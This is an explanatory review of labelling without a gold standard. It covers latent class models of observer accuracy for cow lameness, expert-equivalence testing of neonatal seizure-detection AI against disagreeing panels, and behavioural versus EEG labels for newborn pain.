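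In *Reimagining Lameness Assessments on Farm with Elo-rankings, crowd workers, and AI* (2025), researchers at the University of British Columbia showed people two cows side by side and asked which was lamer, instead of having them score each cow. They paired each of 30 cows with every other, making 435 pairs, and ranked the cows with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Rankings from different experts had an intraclass correlation of 0.81, against 0.44 for ordinary scores. A ranking from untrained online workers matched the experts' ranking at 0.85.

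Comparing two cows is probably easier than remembering what a score of 3 looks like. But each cow appeared in 29 pairs, so an expert's ranking drew on 29 viewings of her, while an ordinary score drew on one. The extra viewings alone would improve agreement. A ranking also doesn't show where lameness begins, and only 3 of the 30 cows were clinically lame by ordinary scoring. If experts and online workers all judge by the arch of the back, they will agree on the ranking even when the arch is misleading.

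### Weighting observers by their estimated errors

Developers who have several observers usually have to reduce their verdicts to one label. Russello, van der Tol and colleagues (2025), in *Lameness detection in dairy cows using pose estimation and bidirectional LSTMs*, for example, merged four observers' scores for each of 272 videos into "normal" or "lame", and their best network matched 85% of the results. A simple majority vote gives a careless observer as much say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each observer is, although nobody knows the right answers. It has four steps:

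1. Guess the true labels. If two of three observers call a cow lame, start by giving her a two-thirds probability of being lame.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate each observer's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share of cows that are lame.
3. Recalculate each cow's probability, giving more weight to the observers who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

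Suppose the method currently estimates that 25% of the cows are lame. It gives observer A a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and gives B and C 60% and 70%. A calls a particular cow lame, while B and C call her sound. If she is lame, the probability of those three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If she is sound, it is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0245. Taking into account that only a quarter of the cows are lame, the probability that she is lame is

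$$\frac{0.25\times0.144}{0.25\times0.144+0.75\times0.0245}=0.66$$

The method therefore sides with A against the majority. A model can train on the 0.66 directly, which preserves some of the doubt.

Multiplying the observers' probabilities in this way is only valid if their errors are independent. The method relies only on the observers' agreement with one another, so if B and C tend to make the same mistakes, it will overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's. For the horse videos in which two-thirds of vets attributed pain in the left hind leg to the left front, it would very likely have chosen the left front too.

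Each observer's sensitivity and specificity are unknown, as is the share of lame cows in the herd. With three observers in one herd, there are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent figures. With two observers, there are five unknowns but only three independent figures, so many different estimates would fit the data equally well.

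### Two observers in two herds

In 1980, Hui and Walter published a latent class model for estimating the accuracy of tests without a gold standard. It uses two tests in two populations, such as two observers who each score the same two herds. *Estimating the sensitivity and specificity of serum ELISA* applies the model to a bowel infection in Canadian beef herds and lists the model's assumptions. The prevalence (the share of animals with the condition) must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be independent. Independence means that if one observer misses a lame cow, the other is no more likely than usual to miss her, and the same holds for false alarms on sound cows.

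Let $p$ be the prevalence in a herd, and $Se$ and $Sp$ each observer's sensitivity and specificity. The shares of cows that both observers call lame, that only A calls lame and that only B calls lame are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both})&=p\,Se_A Se_B+(1-p)(1-Sp_A)(1-Sp_B)\\
P(\text{only A})&=p\,Se_A(1-Se_B)+(1-p)(1-Sp_A)Sp_B\\
P(\text{only B})&=p\,(1-Se_A)Se_B+(1-p)Sp_A(1-Sp_B)
\end{aligned}$$

The share that neither calls lame is the remainder, so it adds no information. Each herd therefore provides three equations, and two herds provide six. There are also six unknowns, namely two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. If the prevalence were the same in both herds, the second herd would only repeat the first three equations.

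Suppose the observers each score 1,000 cows in both herds:

| | Both say lame | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd 1 | 236 | 144 | 164 | 456 |
| Herd 2 | 74 | 96 | 176 | 654 |

A calls 38% of the first herd lame and 17% of the second, a difference of 0.21. B calls 40% and 25% lame, a difference of 0.15. Let $J$ be an observer's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is how much more likely that observer is to say "lame" when a cow really is lame. Then

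$$(p_1-p_2)J_A=0.21,\qquad (p_1-p_2)J_B=0.15$$

The observers also agree on "lame" more often than they would by chance. In the first herd, chance would give 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.152, and the actual share is 0.236, an excess of 0.084. In the second herd the excess is 0.0315. Under the model, this excess equals $p(1-p)J_AJ_B$. Dividing it by the product of 0.21 and 0.15 removes both $J$s:

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=2.67,\qquad \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=1$$

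Prevalences of 40% and 10% satisfy both equations. That makes $J_A$ 0.7 and $J_B$ 0.5. A's rate of false alarms is then 0.38 − 0.40 × 0.7, or 10%, so A has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 80%. The same calculation gives B a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 70%. (Prevalences of 60% and 90% also fit, but only if both observers usually call lame cows sound and sound cows lame.)

The model therefore gives each observer's accuracy and the number of lame cows using only two sets of fallible verdicts. Real counts would also contain sampling error, which can be large if the two prevalences are close. The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful for lameness as well, because observers detect severe cases more easily, and in a herd with more lame cows, the cases may also be more severe.

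### When both observers rely on the same sign

Now suppose that A and B both rely heavily on an arched back to identify lameness. Both tend to miss lame cows that keep their backs straight and to flag sound cows that walk with an arch. In the first herd, the number of lame cows that both observers miss rises from 24 to 56, and the number of sound cows that both flag rises from 12 to 36. The rates of these shared errors change by the same amount in the second herd. Each observer makes as many mistakes as before, but they now misjudge the same cows more often.

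The observers now both say "lame" for 292 cows in the first herd and 118 in the second. Solving the same six equations with the new counts gives these results:

| | Truth | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A's sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| A's specificity | 90% | 97% |
| B's sensitivity | 70% | 80% |
| B's specificity | 80% | 85% |
| Lame in herd 1 | 40% | 38% |
| Lame in herd 2 | 10% | 15% |

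The model counts the extra agreement as skill, so every estimate of accuracy is too high. A now appears to miss one lame cow in twenty, when the true figure is one in five. The data can't reveal the error, because a model with six unknowns can fit six equations perfectly even when its assumptions are false. In the extreme case, two observers who call a cow lame only and always when its back is arched would never disagree, and the model would estimate that both were perfectly accurate.

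A developer who put a vet and a gait camera trained on vets' scores into a Hui–Walter model would run this risk.

### Allowing for shared errors

Researchers can add terms to the model for the correlation between two tests' errors, one for animals with the condition and one for those without. They often do this when both tests detect the same thing. *Evaluation of the Performance of the IDvet IFN-Gamma Test* treated a skin test and a blood test for cattle tuberculosis as dependent because both respond to the same immune reaction. *Optimization of Antimicrobial Use for Sepsis in Calves* is closer to the lameness problem. It compared clinical scores for sepsis that shared some signs, and allowed for dependence between them.

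But the extra terms raise the number of unknowns for two observers in two herds to eight, and there are still only six equations. The problem gets worse with more tests if any pair might share errors. *Evaluating diagnostic tests for bovine tuberculosis in the southern part of Germany* had 21 unknowns for four tests, 12 of them dependence terms, but four tests in a single population provide only 15 independent figures.

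A third test of a different kind helps more. Three tests in two herds give 14 equations with 10 unknowns, including two dependence terms, if only the two gait observers share errors. For cows, the third test could be a hoof examination or an activity sensor of the kind Hudson and colleagues describe. In one study they cite, 21 of 38 lame cows became less active 7 to 10 days before anyone saw them limp. A sensor would also flag cows that slow down for other reasons, such as illness, but those reasons have little to do with whether a sound cow has an arched back. Another vet would add as many equations as the sensor, but probably more shared errors too.

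Researchers can also use prior information, such as earlier estimates of how often a test is wrong. In the German study, the researchers assumed that growing the tuberculosis bacterium from a sample never gives a false positive, which removed one unknown. They also tried using published accuracies and expert opinion to narrow the ranges of the other unknowns. But when the data can't settle a question, the answer comes largely from the prior. *Diagnostic performance of Mycoplasmopsis bovis antibody ELISA tests on bulk tank milk* found that strong priors changed the estimates substantially. Two of its three models with dependence terms did not reach a stable answer. The researchers proceeded with a model that assumed independence, even though all three tests looked for antibodies to the same bacterium.

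Because so much depends on these choices, such studies have a reporting guideline called STARD-BLCM. Under it, researchers should define the hidden condition and state which tests they treated as dependent, where their priors came from and how much the results change under other assumptions. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests* followed the guideline for a bacterial infection in cattle and buffaloes. It counted an animal as infected if the bacterium had ever persisted long enough to cause a detectable immune response, so an animal that had recovered years earlier would still count.

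The definition of lameness would depend on the tests. If two people watch cows walk, the hidden condition is whatever makes both of them call a cow lame, which could be a stiff hip that no longer hurts. With a gait score, an activity sensor and a hoof examination, the hidden condition is closer to a painful foot, and a cow with a sore hip may be classed as healthy.

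## Seizures in newborns: testing an AI against a panel that disagrees

A seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. In newborns it usually follows an injury around the time of birth, such as a lack of oxygen or a stroke. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the activity through electrodes on the scalp, but a person has to decide which parts of the recording show seizures, and specialists sometimes disagree.

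### Why staff miss most seizures at the cot side

Most seizures in newborns cause little or no visible movement. Ryan and Malhotra (2024), in *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit*, cite a study of 526 seizures found on EEG. Only 34% showed on video, and experienced staff noticed 9%. *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines* reports that the seizures came from nine babies, so the percentages are rough. The visible signs can be as slight as lip-smacking or a change in gaze. Seizure drugs can also stop the movements while the electrical activity continues, which makes the treatment seem to have worked.

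Staff can also mistake normal movements for seizures, because healthy newborns startle, tremble, hiccup and jerk in their sleep. Spagnoli and Pisani (2024), in *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, therefore consider observation alone unreliable both for detecting seizures and for ruling them out. They give the definition used by the International League Against Epilepsy, under which a newborn's seizure is an EEG event with sudden, repetitive, evolving waves that have a beginning and an end. The waves often start small and fast, then grow taller and slower as more of the brain becomes involved. Breathing, the pulse and nearby machines can also produce rhythmic waves, but these tend not to evolve.

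Under this definition, a baby that jerks without any change on the EEG is not having a seizure. This makes seizures easier to label than pain, which has to be inferred from indirect signs. However, the definition does not specify how much a wave has to change to count as evolving, and no blood test or scan can show whether a faint 15-second rhythm was a seizure. The reference standard is therefore an expert's reading of the EEG. Many hospitals have no such expert at night or at weekends, which is the main argument for automatic detection.

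### Two sets of recordings, each with three raters

Two sets of recordings have been used to test recent seizure detectors. The Helsinki set is public and comes from *A dataset of neonatal EEG recordings with seizure annotations* (Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues, 2019). The Cork set is private, and its labels come from *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG* (Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues, 2015). *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG* (Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network on both sets. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) used the labels to study the testing methods.

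| | Helsinki | Cork |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 79 | 51 |
| Total recording | 112 hours | 2,548 hours |
| Median length | 74 minutes | 36 hours |
| Raters | Three from one centre | Three from different countries |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Time without seizures to time with | About 6 to 1 | About 50 to 1 |

The agreement is far better than the 0.31 among vets who watched horses on the lunge. The 2015 study covered 70 babies in Cork and London, including those in the Cork set. Its experts disagreed most about seizures shorter than 30 seconds. They also disagreed about whether nine of the babies had seizures. In seven of these nine, only one expert had marked any seizures, and those seizures added up to less than five minutes over the whole recording.

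In the Helsinki set, all three experts found seizures in 39 babies and none found any in 22. They disagreed about the other 18, nearly a quarter of the set. Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues report that all three experts marked 65% of 1,379 seizures. But each expert marked about 460, so the 1,379 seems to be the sum of their separate lists, which counts a seizure three times if all three marked it. Counting each seizure once gives roughly 640, and all three experts marked a little under half of those.

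The two panels also share a member, the Helsinki neurophysiologist Sampsa Vanhatalo, so a detector that does well on both sets has been tested against five different experts, not six.

### Turning three opinions into one label

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, researchers need a single label for each second of EEG. Unanimous consensus keeps only the stretches on which all the experts agree. Majority consensus keeps the whole recording and gives each second the label chosen by at least two of the three experts. In a joint review, the experts look at the disputed stretches together and agree on a label.

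Kljajic and colleagues counted how much of each set the experts agreed on:

| Experts who marked a seizure | Helsinki | Cork |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% of the time | 97.4% |
| One or two | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| All three | 9.8% | 1.4% |

Requiring unanimous consensus discards only 1.2% of the Cork recordings, but seizures are so rare there that this removes nearly half of the time that any expert marked as a seizure. The proportion in Helsinki is almost the same. Like leaving out the borderline cows in the Polish lameness study, requiring consensus therefore leaves only the cases that experts find easy.

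Suppose a detector runs on 1,000 minutes of EEG with about the same split of votes as in Helsinki. All three experts mark 98 minutes as seizure, two mark 28, one marks 57, and nobody marks the other 817. The detector flags 90, 14, 10 and 4 minutes in these groups, respectively. Under unanimous consensus, which leaves out the minutes on which the experts disagree, it finds 90 of 98 seizure minutes, a sensitivity of 92%, and 96% of its alarms are right. Under majority consensus, which counts every minute, the same output finds 104 of 126 seizure minutes, a sensitivity of 83%, and 88% of its alarms are right.

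The choice of rule also changes which babies count as having seizures. *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG* applied a majority vote to the Helsinki set, which classified 8 of the 18 disputed babies as having seizures and the other 10 as not having them.

Adding experts doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Kljajic and colleagues, requiring unanimity discarded more data as panels grew, because one dissenter is enough to exclude a stretch of recording. Larger panels also produced weaker majorities, even when kappa stayed the same. A joint review can correct a simple oversight, but it takes a lot of time, and one or two forceful members may decide the result.

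### Replacing each expert with the AI

An expert equivalence test avoids having to choose a single label. Hogan and colleagues used a version with five steps:

1. Calculate Fleiss' kappa for the three human experts.
2. Replace the first expert's labels with the AI's and calculate kappa again. Do the same for the second and third experts.
3. Subtract the human kappa from each of the three new ones, and average the differences.
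4. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing a random sample of babies from the dataset, to find a 95% confidence interval for the average change.
5. Pass the AI if the interval includes zero.

Their network judges 16 seconds of one EEG channel at a time. They trained it on recordings from 202 newborns in Cork, totalling more than 50,000 channel-hours, in which two specialists had labelled every channel separately. They then tested it on the two sets of recordings with three raters, which they had kept out of training. Against the unanimous labels, the largest network had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 99.2% in Cork, and 72.9% and 98.5% in Helsinki. It detected every seizure longer than five minutes, and most of the seizures it missed lasted less than 30 seconds.

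The researchers built five sizes of network. These are the results of the equivalence test for the largest three:

| Network | Change in kappa, Cork (95% interval) | Change in kappa, Helsinki (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | −0.195 (−0.324 to −0.066) | −0.052 (−0.118 to 0.010) |
| Large | −0.114 (−0.221 to −0.008) | −0.066 (−0.126 to −0.001) |
| Extra large | −0.094 (−0.189 to 0.005) | −0.082 (−0.156 to 0.002) |

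Only the extra-large network passed on both test sets, and Hogan and colleagues call it the first detector of newborn seizures to reach expert level on recordings not used to develop it. Testing on two separate sets gave this claim stronger support than earlier ones had. All seven authors list the Dublin company CergenX among their affiliations.

### How a small sample can help a model pass

The Helsinki results show a weakness in the test. Agreement fell by 0.066 with the large network and by 0.082 with the extra large one, yet the large network failed and the extra large one passed. The extra large network passed because its result was less certain, which made its interval wide enough to reach zero.

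Uncertainty of this kind usually shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. If the average drop in agreement had stayed the same, the extra large network would have failed with about 57 babies instead of 51 in Cork, and about 83 instead of 79 in Helsinki. With ten babies, the interval would have been very wide, and a much worse network could have passed. An interval that includes zero means that the study hasn't ruled out equality, which is much weaker than showing that the network and the experts are equivalent.

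Averaging over the panel also makes the AI's shortfall look smaller. When the AI replaces one of the three experts, only two of the panel's three pairs include it, and agreement in the third pair doesn't change. The panel's kappa therefore falls by about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's agreement with the experts and their agreement with one another. By this rough calculation, the extra large network agreed with individual experts in Cork at a kappa of about 0.66, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.80. In Helsinki the figures were about 0.64 and 0.77. The network's agreement was good, but in both places the best estimate is that it agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

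### Synthetic raters with a known truth

Researchers have used several equivalence tests, and real recordings can't show which is best because nobody knows which raters are right. Kljajic and colleagues got around this by simulating both the seizures and the raters. For each moment of an artificial recording, the program drew a probability that a seizure was happening. The simulated experts followed these probabilities with some random error. Some non-experts saw too many seizures, some saw too few, and others made larger random errors.

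The researchers created 116 datasets, each with 30 raters, of whom between 1 and 29 were experts. Each rater took a turn as the "AI", with the other 29 as the panel. A good test should pass the experts and fail the non-experts. The score below is the share of correct verdicts, weighted towards panels with more experts. A test that passed everyone would score 0.656.

| What the AI has to do to pass | Score |
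|---|---|
| Keep the panel's average Fleiss' kappa close to the human level | 0.96–0.99 |
| The same, with Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa | 0.80–0.99 |
| Pass when it replaces most of the raters, taken one at a time | 0.85–0.93 |
| Agree with the majority vote about as well as the raters agree with one another | 0.84–0.88 |
| Pass whichever rater it replaces | 0.73–0.82 |
| Pass when it replaces at least one rater | 0.66 |
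| Differ from each rater by no more than the raters differ, compared in pairs | 0.66–0.69 |

Kljajic and colleagues recommend the average-kappa test, which did best in every group of datasets, though it tied with the AC1 version when seizures were as common as non-seizures. A test that compares the AI only with the weakest expert on the panel was almost useless, but at least one earlier claim of expert-level detection relied on it.

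Their version is stricter than the one Hogan and colleagues used. It allows the AI to lower agreement by up to a margin they calculate from the uncertainty in the experts' kappa. The AI passes only if the fifth percentile of its results, close to the worst plausible case, stays within that margin, so a wide interval now makes the AI less likely to pass.

The margin for the Helsinki experts was 0.077. The extra large network lowered agreement there by 0.082 on average, so it would appear to fail the stricter test even before allowing for uncertainty. Kljajic and colleagues did not run the test on that network, but they did run it on an older detector whose code is public. That detector clearly failed, with a fifth percentile of −0.176, although it had passed the comparison with the majority vote. The choice of test can therefore decide whether a company may advertise its product as equal to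 an expert.

The stricter test still sets no fixed limit on acceptable disagreement. Its margin shrinks as the sample grows, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the experts' kappa. With thousands of babies, a network that was only trivially worse would fail. Researchers could avoid this by deciding beforehand, on clinical grounds, how large a drop to tolerate.

Two of the four authors, including Hogan, work for CergenX. They had an interest in recommending the type of test that their company's network had passed, although their change to the test seems to work against that network. The simulation code is public, so others can check whether the ranking depends on how the researchers designed the raters.

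### What the area under the curve hides

Papers on seizure detection usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment of seizure than to a randomly chosen moment without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kljajic and colleagues criticise relying on AUC because it does not depend on how rare seizures are.

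A simulated detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity had an AUC of 0.9 whether seizures took up half the recording or one part in 51. When seizures take up half the recording, 90% of the flagged time is seizure. At one part in 51, each hour of seizure comes with 50 hours of ordinary EEG, so the detector correctly flags 54 minutes and wrongly flags five hours. Only about 15% of the flagged time is then seizure, so nurses would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

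The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the model's yes-or-no output follows the labels, would fall from 0.80 to about 0.35 between those two cases. Hogan's smallest and largest networks show the same problem with real recordings. Their AUCs in Helsinki were 0.980 and 0.982, but the smallest network produced about ten times as many false detections per hour as the largest and was far from passing the equivalence test.

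AUC is still useful for comparing models across hospitals with different seizure rates because it doesn't depend on those rates. Kljajic and colleagues recommend reporting it with a measure like the Matthews coefficient, the share of alarms that are correct, and how well the model estimates the minutes of seizure per hour.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Every equivalence test assumes that the experts are worth matching. In the simulations, the experts' errors scattered around a known truth, so agreeing with them was a good sign of accuracy. When most of a simulated panel were non-experts, other non-experts passed more easily.

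Experts can all make the same mistake. Ryan and Malhotra describe a comparison of EEGs using nine electrodes, a common number for newborns, with EEGs using at least sixteen. The nine-electrode EEGs detected 96.8% of the seizures but missed all of one baby's. A whole panel could read that baby's nine-electrode recording and find no seizures, and a network that made the same mistake would still do well on the equivalence test.

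The test can also penalise a model for correctly detecting seizures that are too faint for people to see. If such a model replaced an expert, these detections would lower the panel's kappa, just as false alarms would. A simultaneous recording with more electrodes could help to distinguish faint seizures from false alarms.

### Four cases or eighteen, depending on the panel

Panels usually have three experts, so it matters how much the result depends on which three are chosen. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in adults. Status epilepticus is a prolonged or almost continuous seizure. On EEG, it means at least ten minutes of unbroken seizure activity or seizures totaling at least 12 minutes in an hour. It needs urgent treatment, but treating a patient who doesn't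 have it can do harm.

The study used 604 EEGs from emergency departments, intensive care units and other wards in three American hospital systems. Staff recorded them with a ten-electrode headband made by Ceribell. Five specialists read all 604, and two more read 382. Neither the specialists nor Ceribell's detection software received any information about the patients.

A majority of all available reviewers found status epilepticus in eight recordings. The researchers then formed all ten possible groups of three from the five reviewers who had read every recording, and took a majority vote in each group. The number of cases ranged from 4 to 18 across the groups, with a median of 10. All reviewers had specialist training and had looked at the same written definition before each reading, so a hospital or regulator could reasonably have chosen any of these panels.

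Judged against the full majority, the reviewers' sensitivities ranged from 12.5% to 100%. The reviewer at the bottom recognised one of the eight cases and raised no false alarms. The one at the top recognised all eight but had a specificity of only 86.1%. They seem to have set very different thresholds for the same diagnosis. Because each reviewer's own vote also counted towards the majority, the researchers repeated the comparison without it:

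| | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 60% | 98.7% |
| Ceribell's software | 100% | 93.5% |

The software found more of the cases and raised more false alarms, as a reader with a low threshold would. That may suit an emergency department, but it doesn't show greater skill, since a reviewer could also raise their sensitivity by calling more recordings positive. The software's sensitivity ranged from 67% to 100% depending on whose vote the researchers left out, although its output never changed. With only three to eight cases in each comparison, one missed case could lower the score by a third.

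The software flagged 43 recordings and, judged against the full majority, was right about 7 of them. Alsherbini and colleagues argue that nearly all of the other 36 were abnormal in some way and deserved a neurologist's attention. This is a fair defence of using the software to decide which recordings an expert should read first. But the alert is for status epilepticus, and a doctor who acted on it without an expert reading could give strong drugs to patients who don't need them. The company, Ceribell, is among the authors' affiliations and owns the reviewers' readings, which is a reason for caution here.

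### Why the study used Gwet's AC1

Status epilepticus is rare, so Alsherbini and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox. AC1 differs from kappa only in its estimate of chance agreement. If two raters each give the diagnosis to a share $\pi$ of patients, then

$$p_e(\text{kappa})=\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2,\qquad p_e(\text{AC1})=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

When the diagnosis is rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. Agreement that healthy patients are healthy therefore counts almost fully toward AC1 but hardly at all toward kappa.

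Suppose two reviewers each find status epilepticus in 8 of 604 recordings, but never in the same one. They agree that the other 588 (97.4%) don't show it. Kappa is −0.01, but AC1 is 0.97. In simulations by Kljajic and colleagues, AC1 also stayed above 0.9 under severe imbalance, even when a rater got every seizure wrong. This explains why the AC1 version of the equivalence test did worse when seizures were rare.

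The reported AC1 for the adult EEGs was 0.67 among the five reviewers and 0.68 among all seven. These figures measure agreement on the overall classification of each recording, and they exclude recordings where no label had a majority. Most recordings were classified as normal or merely slow. The figures are therefore a poor measure of agreement on status epilepticus, for which the range from 4 to 18 cases is much more informative.

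### A trial of whether the software helps staff

Even a detector that matches experts is useful only if staff at the cot side act on it. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested this in a randomised trial of ANSeR, an older program developed in Cork. Eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK enrolled 264 newborns who had seizures or were at high risk of them, and the analysis covered 258. All the babies had continuous EEG monitoring. For half of them, a laptop by the cot also displayed the program's estimated probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5.

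Staff recorded on an hourly form whether they had noticed a seizure. Two experts who didn't know which group a baby was in later read each recording independently. A seizure counted only if their markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds, which excluded the short seizures that experts disagree on most. The researchers counted a seizure as recognised if staff marked the form or gave a seizure drug in the hour it occurred or the next.

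| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly cleared | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) |
| Hours containing seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |

The program did not help staff work out which babies had seizures. Their results were slightly worse with it, though the differences could easily be due to chance. But staff who had the program recognised a larger share of the hours in which seizures occurred, by 20.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 37.1). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 25 points. The interval is wide because all 659 seizure hours came from 70 babies, and a few babies with many seizures can shift the result a lot.

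The benefit was larger at weekends, when staff recognised 73.2% of seizure hours with the program and 36.7% without it. A plausible explanation is that fewer EEG specialists are on duty then. If so, hospitals with less expertise might gain more. But the researchers made this comparison only after the trial, and the weekend figures come from 23 babies.

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the program is safe because it did not significantly increase unnecessary drug treatment. Among babies without seizures, 10 of 96 received at least one inappropriate dose with the program, compared with 4 of 92 without it. The interval for the difference, −0.3 to 13.5 percentage points, barely includes zero, as in the equivalence tests. The trial therefore can't rule out that the program leads staff to treat an extra one in ten babies without seizures.

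Randomisation removes some of the problem with the reference standard, because if the experts overlooked certain seizures, they probably did so equally often in both groups. But if the program tends to share the experts' mistakes, staff who follow it will also match the experts more often, as happened with the students who used an AI trained on faulty X-ray labels. That could explain part of the improvement, but probably not much, because the trial counted only seizures on which two experts agreed for at least 30 seconds.

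The trial also did not test whether the babies were better off. Newborns with more seizure activity tend to have poorer development, so doctors treat seizures aggressively. But the brain injury that causes the seizures also harms development, and Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues note a lack of evidence that the seizures themselves do so in human newborns. Researchers would have to follow both groups of children for years to find out whether recognising more seizure hours helps.

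## Pain in newborns: when behaviour and brain activity give different answers

No recording defines pain in a newborn the way an EEG defines a seizure. Doctors long doubted that newborns felt pain and took their crying for a reflex. Until the mid-1980s, infants commonly had surgery, even on the heart, without pain relief, according to the Oxford Uehiro blog's *When you prick me do I not cry?* Opinion changed after researchers found that early pain can harm brain development and that babies do better with pain relief during surgery. Treatment is still patchy. In a large French study cited in *Analgesic Effect of Low-Level Laser Therapy before Heel Lance for Pain Management*, staff gave specific pain relief before only 58.2% of heel pricks, the small cuts that nurses make in a baby's foot to collect blood.

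### From a grimace to a score

Staff usually judge a newborn's pain with a scale that adds up scores for several signs. More than 40 such scales exist (Baxter, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025, *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*). The Premature Infant Pain Profile–Revised (PIPP-R) scores five signs from 0 to 3: a bulging brow, squeezed eyes, a deeper fold beside the nose, a rise in heart rate and a fall in blood oxygen. It adds points for babies who are very premature or asleep, because they tend to react less. A total of 6 or lower means little or no pain, and one above 12 means moderate to severe pain. The Neonatal Infant Pain Scale (NIPS) is simpler and covers the face, crying, breathing, arms, legs and alertness.

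Trained raters agree closely on these scores. The trial in *Analgesic efficacy and safety of morphine* (Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues, 2018) found an intraclass correlation between PIPP-R raters of 0.98 after a heel prick and 0.89 after an eye examination. *Effect of parental touch on relieving acute procedural pain in neonates* (Hauck, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) also reports 0.98. Some of the agreement in the touch trial may be automatic, because software calculated the heart-rate and oxygen points and people scored only the face.

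Raters can agree on a low pain score for a baby who is in pain. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, recorded newborns during a medically necessary heel prick. Only about half grimaced. Of the 38 babies with a complete score on the original PIPP, 24 scored 6 or lower. Those 24 may have felt little pain, or they may have felt pain without showing it.

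Raters can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a baby's pain. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) points out that a baby may cry and grimace because someone is holding its hand still for a needle, however much the needle hurts. Every rater sees the same crying baby, so they may all make the same mistake.

### Two labels for the same heel prick

AI systems for newborn pain use the same signs as the pain scales. *Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection*, a 2026 review, lists the main inputs as facial expressions, crying sounds, and physiological measurements such as heart rate. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (2026) combines two of these by estimating the pulse from slight changes in skin colour on video.

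Even finding a newborn's face can be difficult in an intensive care unit. In *NeoLoc-68*, Bin-Obaid (2026) trained a network to mark 68 points on the face, using 37,459 images from public datasets and 1,123 hand-marked frames from a newborn study. An early version failed to detect 5.3% of faces in the clinical test set, fewer than any other model compared. The network locates features such as the eyes and mouth, but a later program would still have to learn which expressions mean pain.

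One way to label pain data is by the procedure the baby was undergoing. According to the review, the Classification of Pain Expressions (COPE) project was the first published machine-learning study of infant pain. Its researchers photographed 26 newborns during a heel prick and during three other disturbances, including a puff of air and a rub on the heel. The best program distinguished the heel-prick photographs from the others about 90% of the time. Including the other disturbances was a good idea, because a model that could only recognise an upset baby would have done worse. But 26 babies is a very small sample, and the result is convincing only if the researchers tested the program on babies whose photographs they had not used to train it.

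*Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus* uses the same kind of label for brain recordings of premature babies. The model must distinguish one second of EEG without a painful stimulus from the second just after a heel prick. As with induced pain in horses, nobody has to judge whether the baby looks hurt, but here the baby needed the heel prick anyway. The label's weakness is that a prick also involves a touch, a click and perhaps a startle. Hartley and Hauck and their colleagues controlled for this with a sham prick, in which the nurse turned the device so that the blade sprang out without touching the skin.

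The label can instead be a nurse's score. Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026), in *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, studied 1,000 hospitalised newborns to develop an app that scores pain directly, using the Neonatal Pain, Agitation and Sedation Scale (N-PASS). The app could save nurses time and make scoring more consistent. But if a developer trains a model on such scores and tests it on more of them, a good result shows only that the model scores babies as nurses do.

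The 38 babies in the study by Jones and colleagues show how far apart the two labels can be. All 38 had a heel prick, but only 14 scored above 6. Suppose one model copies the PIPP perfectly and another detects every heel prick:

| Model | Babies flagged | Heel pricks detected | Alarms confirmed by PIPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies PIPP | 14 | 37% | 100% |
| Detects every heel prick | 38 | 100% | 37% |

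Each model is perfect by its own label and poor by the other. Neither label reveals how many of the babies were in pain.

### A sugar solution before the heel prick

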